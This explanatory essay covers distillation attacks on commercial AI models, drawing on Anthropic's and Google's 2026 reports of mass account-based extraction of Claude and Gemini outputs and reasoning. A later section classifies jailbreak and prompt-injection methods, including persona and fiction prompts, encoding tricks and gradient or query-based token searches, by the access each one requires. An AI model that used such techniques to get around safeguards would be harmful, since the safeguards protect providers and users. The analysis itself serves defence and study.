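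Distillation means training one model on another model's answers. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones, but providers consider it an attack when a rival does it without permission. The attacker wants good answers, so the queries contain no perturbation to examine, and the evidence comes from the provider's records of accounts and queries.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

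Many of the prompts looked harmless individually. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. Such a prompt became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. The accounts Anthropic linked to DeepSeek also shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times.

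These patterns helped show that an attack was under way, but Anthropic decided who was responsible using IP addresses, request metadata, the infrastructure behind the requests and, in some cases, other companies' observations of the same actors. Anthropic says that request metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that the timing of the MiniMax campaign fitted that company's public product plans.

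Anthropic could see from its own records what the accounts had received. The campaigns concentrated on coding, the use of software tools and multi-step reasoning. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, which is useful for reinforcement learning, and asked it to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer. Anthropic has to infer what the companies did with this material, though it has some evidence. When it released a new model during the MiniMax campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to that model within 24 hours.

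Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), also from February, describes an attempt to get the full reasoning of Google's Gemini models. Users normally see only a summary of this reasoning. The attackers sent more than 100,000 prompts, and Google inferred from the range of questions that they wanted to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning. It also mentions defences that can make a model trained on Gemini's answers perform worse, but doesn't say how they work or name the attackers.

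Anthropic's response in February included new detection systems and stricter checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which the attackers had often exploited. Anthropic also said it was developing changes to its models and API that would make Claude's answers less useful for distillation.

Large-scale collection continued. In June, Anthropic told two US senators that almost 25,000 accounts linked to Alibaba had held more than 28.8 million conversations with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026). Anthropic published its next threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), in September. According to the Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), the report's figure for Alibaba was more than 151 million exchanges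 between May and July, peaking at nearly three million a day from more than 3,500 accounts.

The June and September figures are hard to reconcile. The periods overlap, but the later count has about five times as many exchanges and a seventh as many accounts. Anthropic may have found a separate operation or changed how it counts. The difference matters for detection. The June figures average about 1,150 conversations per account over six weeks, while an account at the September peak sent about 850 messages a day. Adevărul's *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic* reports that Anthropic's head of threat intelligence named thousands of requests from one account as a warning sign, where a few dozen would be normal. An attacker with enough accounts can send far fewer requests from each.

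In October, Anthropic announced new safeguards for Claude's reasoning, which the attackers wanted most. According to the Straits Times article *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, they restrict access to the reasoning and make it harder to probe for it repeatedly through proxy networks. *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that new methods have cut the amount of data distillers collect by around 90% to 99%. Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts.

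Anthropic's response followed a logic similar to that of Wang and colleagues' proposal. It identified the attack, worked out which information the attackers wanted, and restricted that information. But it identified the attack from accounts and traffic, and it knew what had leaked because it had sent the answers itself.

Anthropic itself measured the 90% to 99% reduction. The Straits Times quotes the company as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer "reasoning tokens", so the reduction may not apply to ordinary answers, which are also useful for training. If Anthropic counted only the extraction it detected, the figure would also leave out any distillers who evaded detection. Anthropic reports a false positive rate below 0.1%. If this is a share of requests, a service with 100 million legitimate requests a day could still wrongly block up to 100,000 of them.

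### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can't verify most of these claims, because Anthropic's February post gives totals, descriptions and one approximate prompt, but no logs or account records. Anthropic also competes with the developers it accuses, and it argues in the same post for controls on chip exports to China. None of this makes the accusations false. Google's report supports the claim that such campaigns exist, but it names nobody, so it can't confirm Anthropic's attributions.

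China has publicly rejected the allegations, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not answer CNBC's requests for comment, according to Adevărul.

Some of the alleged methods would be hard for even the provider to detect. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* says that Moonshot allegedly passed nearly 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude and other models in ten days, then used the answers for training. Requests from real customers are varied, so they lack the repetition that Anthropic described in February as a hallmark of distillation. Anthropic also accused another developer, SenseTime, of training on Claude transcripts bought from data vendors. A developer that buys transcripts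 sends the provider no queries, like an attacker who works on a substitute model.

### Identifying attacks from the prompt

Prompt attacks on language models are closer to adversarial examples, because the attacker changes the input to make the model misbehave. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. Researchers usually group jailbreaks by how the text works rather than by what the attacker could read from the model.

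*Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) describes a detector built around seven families of attack prompts, including impersonation and fictional scenarios, persuasion, and encoding the request to disguise it. Someone who had seen only chat replies could write most of these kinds of prompt, so identifying a prompt's family reveals little about the attacker's access to the model.

*Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes token-level from prompt-level attacks, which is more relevant to access. In token-level attacks, a program searches for individual tokens that suppress the model's refusal, often using gradients but sometimes using only queries. In prompt-level attacks, a person or another language model writes readable text and revises it. *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense* (2026) sorts attacks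 directly by access into white-box and black-box methods, and its white-box category includes attacks that use the model's internal activations.

| How the attacker finds the prompt | What they need |
|---|---|
| Token search with gradients | The parameters of some model, such as an open one |
| Token search with queries | Replies, or token probabilities if the search compares scores |
| Readable text, written and revised by a person or a language model | Chat replies |

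A string of apparently meaningless tokens suggests that a program searched for it, but the program may have used either gradients or queries. As with images, even a gradient search shows only that someone had at least gradient access to some model. Text is also easier to reuse than most image perturbations, since anyone can copy a published jailbreak into a chat window without access to any other model.

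*SoK* (2026) classifies prompt injection attacks, in which an attacker places instructions in text that a model reads so that the model follows them. It sorts prompts by features of the text, such as altered characters or meaningless sequences, and doesn't consider the search method. This is sensible for a defender who has only the text, but a correct classification doesn't reveal how the attacker found the prompt.

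A search for studies that infer an attacker's access from the prompt itself found none.
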